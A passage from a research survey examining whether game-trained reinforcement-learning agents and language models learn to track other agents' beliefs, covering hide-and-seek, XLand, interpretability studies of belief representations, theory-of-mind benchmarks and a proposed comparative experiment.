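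We can test whether a strategy relies on what the opponents know by asking whether it would still work if they knew where everyone and everything was. A locked shelter would still keep out seekers that knew exactly who was inside, and locking the ramps and boxes would still work too. The seekers' ramp and surfing strategies don't rely on the hiders' ignorance either. Only running and hiding depends on an aspect of the opponent's mind, what it can see, and the reward gives the hiders direct feedback about that.

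The hiders learned to lock the ramps only after the seekers had started using them, over some ten million episodes in which a loose ramp often led to a loss. Hiders can learn this from reward in that many episodes without representing what the seekers intend, even though locking the ramps looks like foresight about the seekers' plans.

Hiders could still benefit from giving seekers a false belief in this game. For example, a hider might enter a shelter in view of the seekers and then slip out the other side, so that they waste time breaking in. None of the six strategies works like this. Perhaps the hiders didn't need it, because a shelter that nobody can enter is safer than one that only fools some opponents. Competition rewards any improvement, and here the agents improved mostly by learning to move objects.

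The agents also had little reason to tell opponents apart. They shared one set of weights, so at any point in training every opponent used the same policy. Baker and colleagues found that agents with separate weights went through the same six stages but needed more experience.

The training was large for its time. A network of 1.6 million parameters needed 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps, over 34 hours to learn to lock the ramps. Runs that used much less data for each update to the network never converged. When the researchers varied the layout less, fewer stages appeared, and sometimes the hiders just used boxes as movable shields. Baker and colleagues expect no seventh stage from the game as it stands, because its strategy space is bounded.

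### Did the skills carry over?

Baker and colleagues then gave the agents five other tasks in the same physical world. They compared them with agents trained from scratch and with agents that had first trained on a bonus for reaching rarely visited states. Hide-and-seek training helped slightly on three tasks:

- locking a box and returning to the starting point;
- discovering the order in which four boxes can be locked;
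- placing boxes on marked sites.

On a fourth task, building a shelter around an object, the hide-and-seek agents learned slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch and ended up no better. This is surprising, since hiders routinely build shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse.

The fifth task has the most bearing on belief tracking. An agent watches six boxes move left or right until a wall hides them, and a classifier then has to predict from the agent's hidden state how many went each way. An agent needs this kind of memory before it can represent that someone else has missed a change. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse on this task than agents trained with the exploration bonus. None of the five tasks tested what an agent understood about other agents, so the results don't show whether hide-and-seek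 taught anything about minds. They do show that agents can learn an impressive sequence of strategies without gaining general abilities, even for handling boxes.

### XLand's millions of tasks

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, replaced the single game with a system that generates games. Each task in their environment, XLand, has three parts:

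- The **world** is a 3D landscape of floors and ramps, with starting positions for the objects and players. A nine-by-nine grid of tiles already allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts.
- The **game** gives each player a goal made of relations such as being near, holding or seeing something. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere near a yellow one, or else to see an opponent. With about 200 relations and up to three options of three relations each, there are more than 10³⁷ two-player games.
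- The **co-players** come from earlier training. At first there were only two, one that did nothing and one that acted at random. The best agent of each generation then joined them.

A player earns a reward of 1 for every step in which its goal is satisfied, up to 900 per episode. It knows its own goal but not the other players' goals.

Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so before an agent trains on a task, the system runs the agent and a random policy on it for ten episodes each. The agent trains on the task only if the random policy does badly and the agent has a good chance of beating it but doesn't already score highly. The exact thresholds change during training as agents in a population compete and better ones replace worse ones.

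So the curriculum comes partly from the designers' generator and partly from the agents. Unlike the opponents in hide-and-seek, the co-players don't learn while the agent trains with them. They improve only from one generation to the next.

According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the fifth and last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million tasks and 200 billion steps.

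Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on 11,746 new tasks, made by combining each of 1,678 world-game pairs with each of seven co-players. The agent earned some reward in 95% of the tasks, and they found that the rest were impossible even for humans. This is a lenient measure, because one rewarded step is enough. For a stricter measure, they divided the agent's score by an estimate of the best achievable score, based on agents they had already trained. The agent's median on this measure was 112%, and its 10th percentile was 82%.

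The agent also played hide-and-seek, which was not among its training games. Stooke and colleagues matched 13 versions of the agent, from different points in training, against one another in all 169 combinations. Later versions generally hid and sought better, with no sign of the forgetting that can occur when agents train together.

### What the XLand agents did about other players

The agent sometimes seems to take account of who it is playing with. In a version of the game of chicken, where each player can cooperate or try to dominate, later versions of the agent cooperated more with copies of themselves but tended to dominate very early versions. Stooke and colleagues suggest this is simply because cooperation needs two capable players. If an early version can't do its part, the agent may end up dominating it without having judged its ability.

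In other cases, the agent responded to other players' actions but ignored their goals. Players can carry a tagging gadget that removes an object or another player for three seconds. The agent used it on players holding an object that mattered for its own goal, whatever those players intended.

A game modelled on rock-paper-scissors gives a clearer example. Holding a purple sphere beats holding a yellow one, and the agent's opponent only ever wanted yellow. An agent that had inferred this preference could have picked up the purple sphere and kept it. The final agent instead stole the yellow sphere, which earned reward but meant fighting over the one object the opponent wanted.

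The agent also failed a task that required it to lead another player. The co-player's goal was to stay near the agent, and the agent earned reward when the co-player stood on a particular floor. The agent only had to walk there and let the co-player follow, but it never earned reward. Stooke and colleagues say that it lacked the theory of mind to manipulate the co-player's movements. It couldn't see the co-player's goal, and it didn't experiment to find out how the co-player would react, as it would have needed to.

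The training may explain this failure. The agent can't get most co-players onto a chosen floor, and the filter drops tasks in which it can't beat a random policy, so it probably had little practice at leading anyone. After about 30 minutes of further training on an easy version of the task, it reliably lured the co-player to the right floor. But by then it had practised with a player that always followed, so it could have succeeded just by habitually walking to that floor, and neither the failure nor the later success involves a belief.

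XLand includes some direct teaching about other players. An extra part of the agent's network learns to predict whether the relations in its goal currently hold, using the true answers as labels. One possible relation is that an opponent sees the agent, so goals that include it provide a label for what another player sees, but never for what that player believes.

Stooke and colleagues also examined the agent's internal activity in 30,000 episodes. From it they could tell whether the agent was holding something and whether it was currently earning reward, which it never observes directly. They could not tell whether a relation held if it belonged only to options in the goal that the agent wasn't pursuing. The agent seems to represent mainly what matters for its current plan, so we should expect it to represent another player's beliefs only if its plan depends on them. The properties the researchers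 discuss don't include anyone's beliefs. In its own summary, DeepMind cautions that the agents' intentions are hard to pinpoint and that much of what they do looks accidental, though it happens consistently.

### Adapting within an episode

An agent that meets an unfamiliar player has to learn about it quickly, from what happens in the episode. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built more than 80 test scenarios around this problem. Agents train together on a game and are then tested in new situations with co-players they haven't met. The scenarios cover social dilemmas, reciprocity, sharing resources and dividing up work. Leibo and colleagues could create so many because co-players are part of an agent's environment, so training new ones produces new tests. The tests revealed weaknesses in standard training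 methods that training scores had not shown. A population can do well in training by adapting to its own members, as the Hanabi agents did with their private codes.

XLand's successor gave its agent a better way to learn during an episode. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, added hidden rules to the worlds, which raised the number of possible tasks above 10⁴⁰. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close together, leaving a purple cube. The agent, AdA, gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory between them, so it can discover the rules in early attempts and use them in later ones without changing its weights. On new tasks it adapted within minutes, about as fast as trained human players.

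AdA needed memory that can look back at many earlier moments, and an ordinary recurrent network could not adapt in these worlds. This is one more reason not to read too much into failures by small recurrent agents, such as the one in SymmToM. But AdA's main achievement was learning hidden rules about objects. Inferring a hidden fact about another player is a similar problem, and more recent work has studied it directly.

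In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each of 100 rounds, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher in a single round by defecting, but both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect.

Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against simple players defined by five probabilities. These are the player's chances of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Weis and colleagues drew the probabilities at random and never told the agent whom it was facing.

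The agents learned to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting when they trained only with another learner, or when they received a description of their opponent at the start of each episode. Cooperation therefore seems to have depended on having to work out who the other player was.

Weis and colleagues' explanation involves extortion. With the usual textbook payoffs, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector earns 5 against a cooperator, who earns 0. Suppose an extortioner cooperates 60% of the time after its partner has cooperated, and never after its partner has defected. A partner that always cooperates earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 per round, compared with 1 if it always defects. A partner that adapts will therefore cooperate, and the extortioner will earn 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 per round.

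Two such extortioners soon end up defecting against each other and earn 1 each. Either could then raise its average to 1.8 by always cooperating, so both have a reason to cooperate more.

Weis and colleagues tested the steps of this explanation separately. An agent trained only against the simple players learned to identify its opponent during an episode and move towards the best reply. They then froze that agent and trained a second one against it, which learned to extort it. When two extortioners trained against each other, both became more cooperative. An agent that already knows it is facing another learner can presumably settle on defection from the start, which leaves its opponent no way to influence it.

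This is good evidence that reward and varied opponents can teach agents to infer a partner's type, in line with the results from Overcooked. One of the two training methods included a network that learned to predict the whole course of the game, including the opponent's moves. The other trained agents on reward alone, and they also learned to cooperate.

But the types are simple enough that an agent can estimate the five probabilities by counting how often its opponent cooperates after each outcome. Both players see every move, so neither can have an outdated belief about what has happened. Extortion doesn't require a model of the victim's mind either, since a fixed rule like the one above is enough. Cooperation by itself would be weak evidence even of opponent modelling. Aru and colleagues point out that tit-for-tat, which just repeats the other player's last move, can earn high rewards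 in such games.

### Why open-ended worlds might still be the right place

Children don't learn theory of mind by practising false-belief tests such as the Sally-Anne test, and Aru and colleagues conclude that agents shouldn't be expected to either. They argue that researchers should let agents learn in a rich world with many others and save the tests for afterwards. They add that perhaps no simple reward would necessarily produce theory of mind. If so, looking for a single task that requires it could be a mistake.

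However, hide-and-seek and XLand suggest that variety is not enough to teach agents to track beliefs. The hiders faced new problems for hundreds of millions of episodes, but they could solve them by using boxes, without tracking what the seekers believed. XLand varies landscapes, goals and partners widely, but this helps only if agents often earn more reward by knowing what another player has missed. A much smaller world could do more to encourage belief tracking if it regularly created such situations.

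Aru and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was unknown whether XLand agents had theory of mind. The agents' failure at the following task had already partly answered this, though that task concerned another player's goal. XLand's rules would also allow a test of false belief. The tagging gadget removes an object, which then reappears where it was at the start of the episode. Suppose an agent earns reward for being near a co-player, who puts a purple sphere on a ledge and walks away. The agent then tags the sphere, which reappears elsewhere, and the co-player wants it back. The agent should wait at the ledge unless the co-player saw the sphere reappear, in which case it should go to the sphere's new location.

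Aru and colleagues don't expect theory of mind to simply "pop out" of open-ended training. Besides faces, human infants pay special attention to speech, hands, eyes and the way living things move, which all give clues to what others are thinking. Some areas of the human brain also respond selectively when people consider other minds. Aru and colleagues compare such biases to the built-in structure that helps image-recognition networks recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. Nobody yet knows what the equivalent structure for understanding minds would be. Two of them had already compared the objectives and learning signals of brains and machines in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (Aru and Vicente, 2018), and concluded that scaling up the algorithms of the time would most likely not produce human-level theory of mind.

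Aru and colleagues also suggest that agents in open-ended worlds might need the abilities of large language models, because language seems important for children's understanding of false beliefs. Researchers could then vary how often an agent encounters words such as "think" and "know", an experiment that would be unethical with children. Such an agent might well pass a false-belief test, but researchers would need to compare it with an otherwise identical agent without language to find out how much it had learned from the other agents.

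## Do game-trained agents track beliefs the way language models do?

Nobody has yet found a record of another agent's beliefs inside an agent trained open-endedly. In several language models, however, researchers have located internal activity that corresponds to what a character in a story believes, and have changed the models' answers by altering that activity. These results give some idea of what to look for inside an agent trained by reward.

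A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. The lists pass through dozens of layers, and each layer adds to the numbers in them. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a query from the later token and a key from each earlier token, and copies most from the tokens whose keys best match the query.

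### What Noor believes about the milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for beliefs in Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. Each story ends with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." Zhu and colleagues labelled every statement by whether it was true and whether the story's main character believed it, then trained linear probes on each attention head to predict the two labels.

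Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Most were no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but a group in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy.

Scores above 80% suggest that the network had already combined what happened with what Noor saw. Noor believes the true statement if she saw the swap and the false one if she didn't, so the answer depends on a combination of two facts. A linear probe can't compute that combination itself. If a head carried the two facts only separately, the best linear rule would be right in three of the four cases, or 75%. However, some of the best head's score will be due to luck, because it was selected from many.

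Zhu and colleagues then steered two models by pushing the activity of their most informative heads in the direction that represented "the character believes this, and it is false". Meanwhile, the models answered two-option questions about characters' beliefs. Each story had a true-belief and a false-belief version, and the last column gives the share of stories for which a model got both right.

| Model | True belief | False belief | Both |
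|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Pushes in random directions changed little, so the activity along this direction does affect the answers. Mistral also became much better at telling the two versions apart, but DeepSeek improved on false beliefs and got worse on true ones, so its score for getting both versions right hardly changed. The push seems to have made DeepSeek more inclined to treat any character as mistaken, which is roughly the expected effect of applying a direction with this meaning to every story.

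The direction that Zhu and colleagues found with belief questions partly carried over to other questions. It raised Mistral's false-belief score from 30% to 40% when the model had to predict what a character would do, and from 22% to 38% when it had to infer a belief from an action. But the true-belief score on the second task fell from 91% to 73%.

### Following Bob and Carla through the network

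Steering shows that some activity matters, but not how the model arrives at its answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced those steps in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob or Carla believes is in one of the containers. In the prompt, they tell the model that characters form beliefs only by acting or observing, and that the answer is "unknown" if a character has no belief about the container.

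Prakash and colleagues built a dataset of such stories, CausalToM, from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 contents. Of the 15 models they tried, only three scored above 80% both with and without sentences about who could see whom: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They studied these three and ran each experiment on 80 cases that the model answered correctly.

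Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B, the answer comes about as follows:

1. The model labels each character, object and content by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second. The labels for characters and objects sit at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34.
2. By layers 33 to 38, the token "coffee" also holds copies of the labels for Carla and the cup. This binds the character, the object and the content together.
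3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their labels reach the last token of the prompt. There they work as a query that matches the copies stored at "coffee". The last token receives the label "second content", but not yet the word.
4. Between layers 52 and 56, this label leads attention back to "coffee", and the word itself arrives.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The model makes two copies of a label, stores one next to the information it belongs to, and carries the other forward to the place where it will use that information. They suggest that this is useful because the model processes the story before the question, so it can store everything with labels and later retrieve only what the question requires.

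Their main evidence comes from activation patching, in which they copied the last token's activity from a second story into the original. In the second story, Carla and her cup come first, and the cup contains tea. When they copied the activity from after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because the activity already contained the word. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The copied activity held the label "first content", because the correct content comes first in the second story. In the original story, the first content is Bob's beer. It is hard to see how a model that simply carried the word forward could make this error.

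They checked the binding step in a similar way. When they changed the labels of the characters and objects early on, the answer stayed the same because both copies of the labels changed together and still matched. When they changed the labels but held the stored copies fixed, the model gave the other drink.

### When Carla can see Bob

Now suppose the question is what Carla believes the *bottle* contains. She didn't fill it, so the answer is "unknown". If the story adds that Carla can observe Bob's actions, the answer becomes "beer".

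The model handles this with a third lookback. It creates a label for the sentence about who can see whom and copies it to the later tokens. Between layers 24 and 31, those tokens use the label to fetch information about the character in view. Prakash and colleagues think this information is Bob's order label, which would let the model find what Bob put in the bottle, but they could not establish this with only two characters.

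One experiment tested the third lookback by copying the model's activity from a story in which Carla can see Bob into one in which she cannot. Copying it at the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to "beer" in layers 10 to 23, while copying it at the question worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither change worked alone, but both together did. We would expect this if the two copies of a label have to match.

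It is unclear whether this is belief tracking, because characters in these stories never hold false beliefs. They either know what a container holds or don't. Without the visibility sentences, asking what Bob believes the bottle contains is much the same as asking what he put in it, so the first two lookbacks may be a general memory for who did what. The third is more specific to minds, because it changes what a character knows based on what the character can see.

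Prakash and colleagues also ran some of their tests on BigToM, the set of stories that includes Noor's, in which characters do hold false beliefs. The same steps appeared in similar layers, but the model carried them out using different directions in its activity. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. When they added a third character, all three models still succeeded on stories without visibility sentences, but none succeeded reliably on stories that included those sentences.

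*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) gives another account, in which a model separates belief from reality by how it routes information over one shared slot. If that is right, researchers who look for separate records of the partner's belief *b* and the true location *w* may not find them, even in a model that answers correctly.

### Where language models still go wrong

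Behavioural tests cover many more models. For *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) turned 46 kinds of psychological test into 8,513 items in Chinese and English and gave them to 22 models, the newest from late 2025. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The Llama 2 models from 2023 were right about half the time, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max were right more than 80% of the time. Average accuracy was 90% to 100% on many of the question types that earlier benchmarks had used.

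The models did worst at judging what another person perceives. Their median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, while the human annotators agreed on every answer. Models that score below chance are making a consistent mistake rather than guessing. However, Tong and colleagues built one of their perspective tasks by swapping new nouns into only five examples, so a single misunderstanding could have made many answers wrong.

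Children master early the idea that someone who looks will know, and only later the idea that people can hide their emotions. GPT-5.1 scored only 62% on a test of the first but 96% on a test of the second. Across the models, accuracy was about 15% lower on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones.

These scores may be too low for models that can reason before answering, and newer models may do better. GPT-5.1's score may be too high, because it wrote many of the questions and the researchers revised or discarded questions where its answers differed from the human annotators'.

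Tomer Ullman gave another reason to doubt high scores on familiar stories when he argued in 2023 that language models fail theory-of-mind tests with trivial changes. Suppose Sally's basket and Anne's box are made of glass. Sally can see the marble as soon as she comes back, so a model that still expects her to look in the basket is probably reproducing the usual ending.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* exposes this mistake by pairing each false-belief gridworld story with a true-belief version. Two agents move between three rooms, and a closed door stops an agent from seeing what happens behind it. In the true-belief version, the door stays open. Given video frames and text, GPT-4o answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 6.2% of the true-belief ones. Given text alone, Llama-3.3-70B scored 100% and 0%, the same as if it had always answered that the agent is mistaken.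 Doubao-1.5-Pro avoided this failure on first-order questions, answering them all correctly from text, but it got both versions right in only 50.9% of the second-order pairs.

The instability also appears in the models' internal activity. According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models*, representations of what is true in a story stay fairly stable when the wording of a prompt changes, but representations of a character's belief shift even when the change should make no difference. These belief representations are more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

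### Putting the two kinds of system side by side

No study seems to have put a game-trained agent and a language model through the same false-belief episodes and compared their activity. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* has suitable episodes, but it tested only models that had already learned from text. For now, the comparison has to draw on separate experiments.

| | Agents trained by reward | Language models |
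|---|---|---|
| What researchers have found inside | A partner's speed, location or likely destination, and whether a rival sees food | Who did what, who can see whom, and whether a character believes a statement |
| Whose belief | Nobody's, unless the designers supplied beliefs or labels | A character's, separate from what is true in the story |
| Strongest evidence | Disabling units that track a partner's position | Steering or replacing belief-related activity |
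| Nesting | No convincing second-order result | Second-order answers, but less reliable than first-order ones |
| Transfer | New partners in the same game | New stories and, in part, new kinds of question |

The language models are ahead in every row of the table, and the gap in evidence is wider than the table shows. The probe used to detect whether a dominant agent saw the food could equally have been detecting the subordinate's decision to stay away. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by recording the model's activity before asking it anything, when it had no answer to prepare.

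But the language models had an easier task, because they read in the story that Noor did not see the swap. An agent in a gridworld has to infer what another agent saw from positions, headings and walls. Both kinds of system seem to struggle with this inference. The language models tested in CogToM did worst on questions about perception, and when researchers divided the Standoff problem into modules, the module that learned when the opponent could see transferred worst to new trials.

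A language model is also outside the story it reads. Zhu and colleagues treat the all-seeing view as the model's own belief, but the model has nothing to gain from knowing what is in the pitcher. An agent in a game sees only part of its world and, like its partner, may be wrong about it. It has to keep its own uncertain beliefs separate from its partner's, and its reward depends on both.

Evidence about nested beliefs is weak for both game-trained agents and language models. With steering, Qwen2-VL, a model that processes images and text, got both questions right in 24.2% of second-order pairs, up from 15.4%. LLaVA-NeXT-Video rose from 0.2% to 10.2%. Random guessing would get 25%. Steering improved the models' answers, but these results are far from showing that the models contain a working representation of what one agent thinks another believes.

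### Why similar read-outs can hide different mechanisms

A probe on the last layer could find "the partner believes west" in both a game-trained agent and a language model, even if the two networks computed it very differently. A recurrent agent can't look at earlier observations again, so its hidden state has to carry whatever it needs to know about its partner's belief from step to step. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, keeps activity for every earlier token, so it can delay computing the belief until a question makes it relevant, as in the lookbacks.

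In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between a theory of mind and a model of one situation. They propose treating a theory of mind as a small programming language with built-in words such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". A person would use the language to write a model of any situation, with any number of people and any depth of nesting. How a neural network might implement such a language is a separate question.

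On this view, two networks could share a theory of mind but implement it with different circuits. A network could also model one situation well without having a theory. For example, an agent might have a single slot for where its one partner thinks the food is. It would track that belief, but it could not store a second partner's belief or the first partner's belief about the agent itself. Bob and Carla's mechanism, which stores information under labels, looks more flexible, but its difficulty with three characters suggests it has limits too.

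Researchers can compare whole networks without choosing a fact to probe for. They show both networks the same episodes and measure, within each network, how far apart the activity is for every pair of episodes. The correlation between the two sets of distances measures representational similarity. The networks' units don't need to correspond, so this method can compare a recurrent agent with a language model.

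A high correlation means that the two networks treat the same episodes as alike. It need not mean that both represent beliefs. Suppose both networks record the same ten yes-or-no facts about the board with equal strength, and only the first also records whether the partner believes the food is in the west. If the facts vary independently, the correlation between the squared distances is

√(10/11) ≈ 0.95.

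The networks look almost identical, although one has no trace of the partner's belief.

A low correlation can be just as misleading. Suppose the food can be in only two places. One network records where it is and where the partner thinks it is, while the other records where it is and whether the partner is up to date. Either record can be worked out from the other. But if each fact is coded as +1 or −1, the correlation over the four possible episodes is −0.5.

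Comparing only twin episodes removes the first problem, because they have the same board and differ only in what the partner saw. But similarity is no better than a probe at showing that a network uses the information.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Existing studies contain most of the controls needed for a direct comparison. The comparison could use a version of Standoff with rooms and doors. In Standoff, a learner competes with a partner for the treats in five boxes and has to predict which box a mistaken partner will choose. The partner's program would keep a record of its beliefs, which experimenters could use afterwards as labels for probes, but the learner would never receive it.

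The learners would train only on reward, and would differ in three ways:

- **Network.** Half would be recurrent, and half would be transformers that can attend to earlier observations.
- **Partners.** Half would always meet the same partner, and half would meet partners with different speeds, fields of view and preferences.
- **Influence.** Half could open and close the door that controls what the partner sees. For the others, the door would follow recordings from the first group, so that both groups see similar evidence.

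This gives eight combinations. Ten training runs of each would produce 80 agents, and the researchers should report all of them, not just the best runs as in Overcooked. Three more agents would help interpret the results: one without memory, one with untrained random weights as a baseline for the probes, and one that receives the partner's true beliefs as an input.

A compromise between training with no mistaken partners and training with every kind is to let partners miss only single swaps behind a closed door during training, and save other mistakes for the tests. There, a partner might miss a swap because it was facing the other way, miss two swaps in a row, or be right about one treat and wrong about the other. The learner should already know from its own experience that it can't see through walls or behind itself.

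Each false-belief test needs a matching true-belief test, and an agent should get credit only if it passes both. Some tests could also use Standoff's reversed payoff, which rewards the agent for choosing the same box as its partner. After brief practice with this payoff, an agent that keeps a separate record of its partner's belief should succeed even when the partner is mistaken in ways the practice did not cover.

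A program would then turn the same episodes into text for an open-weight language model, whose weights would stay fixed. One version would give only positions, headings and doors, and a second would also include who saw what. If the model passes with the second version but fails with the first, its difficulty is in working out what the partner can see rather than in tracking what the partner believes.

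The most informative intervention would follow the design of Prakash and colleagues' beer-and-tea experiment. In the original episode, the partner sees the large treat in box 1 and watches it move to box 3. The treat then moves to box 5 unseen, so the partner believes it is in box 3, the second place it occupied. In the donor episode, the partner sees the treat in box 2 and misses its move to box 4, so it believes the treat is in box 2, the first place it occupied. The experimenters copy the activity that carries the partner's belief from the donor episode into the original. If that activity represents a location, the learner should act as though the partner will go to box 2. If it represents an order label, as it did in the language models, the learner should act as though the partner will go to box 1. In both cases, the learner's own record of the treat should stay at box 5.

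| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Agents pass the new tests, and the copied activity points to box 1 in both kinds of system | Reward alone can produce belief tracking, by a mechanism like that of language models |
| Agents pass, but the copied activity points to box 2 in them and to box 1 in the language model | Agents can track beliefs, by a different mechanism |
| Agents pass only the kinds of episode they trained on | They learned rules for familiar cases |
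| Probes find the partner's belief, but changing that activity has no effect | The information is present, but the agents don't use it |
| Agents fail, while the agent that receives the partner's beliefs does much better | Tracking beliefs would have paid, but training did not find it |
| Agents fail, and the agent that receives the partner's beliefs does no better | The game gave too little reason to track beliefs, or was too hard for other reasons |

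Comparing the eight combinations would also help explain why and how agents track beliefs. If only agents with varied partners passed, that would support the view that playing with strangers forces an agent to infer what others know. If only those that controlled the door passed, agents would seem to learn about a partner's belief because they can change it. If the transformers used order labels while the recurrent agents stored locations, the mechanism found in language models would seem to depend more on the kind of network than on learning from human text.

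## Do language models gain theory of mind by playing with each other?

A language model has learned about minds from text before its first game, unlike an agent trained only on reward. If it reads other players better after thousands of games, the games helped, but they might not have helped without the text. Experiments with language models therefore measure how much social pressure adds to what a model learned from text, not whether social pressure is enough by itself.

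The benefit of the games is also easy to overestimate. A model that has never played may lose because it makes illegal moves or answers in the wrong format, and almost any training will correct that. The most useful comparison is with a model that practiced just as much, but without the part of the training that should teach it about others.

### Rewarding correct answers

Researchers can also skip the games and reward a model for answering theory-of-mind questions correctly. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions:

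- **HiToM** has template stories in which characters move objects and leave the room, with questions about beliefs nested up to four deep.
- **FANToM** has conversations that people join and leave, so some of them miss what others said.
- **ExploreToM** has false-belief stories that its designers generated to be hard for language models.

They trained a separate copy of the model on each of the seven combinations of these sets, with 900 examples per set. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the right format earned another 0.1. For the first three tests, the table gives the score of the copy trained only on the matching set. No copy trained on the other two tests, so for those the table gives the range across all seven copies.

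| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 44.4% | 82.9% |
| FANToM, two-option questions | 27.0% | 91.5% |
| ExploreToM | 57.5% | 85.1% |
| OpenToM | 59.2% | 56.9% to 61.8% |
| FANToM, list questions | 43.0% | 40.9% to 45.9% |

The copies improved greatly on the kinds of question they had practised but hardly at all on the others. OpenToM's stories resemble the Sally-Anne test, so a model that had learned to track beliefs in general should have improved on OpenToM too. About 600 OpenToM questions were enough to detect a gain of 20 points or more, but could have missed a gain of a few points.

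The list questions use the same conversations as the two-option questions but ask for everyone who knows a certain fact. The copy trained only on FANToM scored 91.5% on the two-option questions and 40.9% on the lists, where it did slightly worse than the untrained model. If it had tracked what each person knew, it could have used that information for both kinds of question. The untrained model scored 27% on the two-option questions, well below chance, so it could reach 73% by learning only to reverse its choices.

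The results on HiToM were even stranger. A copy trained on first- to third-order questions scored 73% on first-order questions and 94% on fourth-order ones, which it had not been trained on. Before training, the model scored 66% and 34%, respectively. A copy trained only on fourth-order questions fell to 35% on first-order ones. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the copies exploited patterns in the story templates, but don't identify the patterns.

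One possible explanation is timing. What A thinks B thinks C thinks usually depends on what happened before the first of them left the room, and that first departure tends to come earlier when a question names more characters. A rule that favours early locations would therefore work best on the most deeply nested questions and badly on the simplest.

*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. It starts from a finding by Yuling Gu and colleagues that language models can often identify what a character believes but fail to use this when predicting what the character will do. The models in this study therefore write a short rule before answering. In the story about Noor and the milk, the rule might be that if Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk, she will make the latte with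 it. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 2, and including a rule earns a smaller reward.

Five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters averaged 74.2% accuracy across four benchmarks after training with this method. They averaged 67.0% after training to reason freely before answering, and 45.5% without training. Asking the untrained models to write a rule first raised their average to 52.4%, so part of the gain came from using knowledge they already had.

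The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Oh and colleagues tested their models on new examples from the same four benchmarks they trained on, including OpenToM. Their 7-billion-parameter model rose from 46.5% to 90.5% on OpenToM, while Sarangi and Salam's copies, which had trained on other sets, stayed near 60%. The scores aren't directly comparable, because Oh and colleagues used shorter stories and coarser questions. But Oh and colleagues' results show only that writing rules helps a model master a benchmark it trained on; they don't show that the skill carries over to a different one.

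The rules are weak evidence of understanding, since the reward checks only that a rule contains the word "if" followed by some text. Oh and colleagues also gave another model, GPT-4o-mini, the stories with the rules added. Rules from the larger models mostly raised its accuracy, so they contain useful information. However, the rule about Noor nearly states the answer, so GPT-4o-mini may have benefited from the first model's conclusions rather than from general principles.

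### Can winning alone teach a model to read others?

A player that misjudges the others tends to lose, so a game gives feedback on theory of mind without anyone having to write questions about beliefs. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves. They kill a villager each night, and each day the group discusses who the werewolves are and votes to remove someone. Villagers have to work out who is lying while the werewolves try to avoid suspicion.

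Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on Werewolf and five similar games. One player learned while fixed language models controlled the other players, and the learner received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. Its average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 in Avalon. In Werewolf, it peaked at about 0.88, then fell back to 0.38, and in a shorter version called One Night Werewolf, it ended close to where it began. Zhang and colleagues conclude that winning and losing do not reliably teach the skills these games require.

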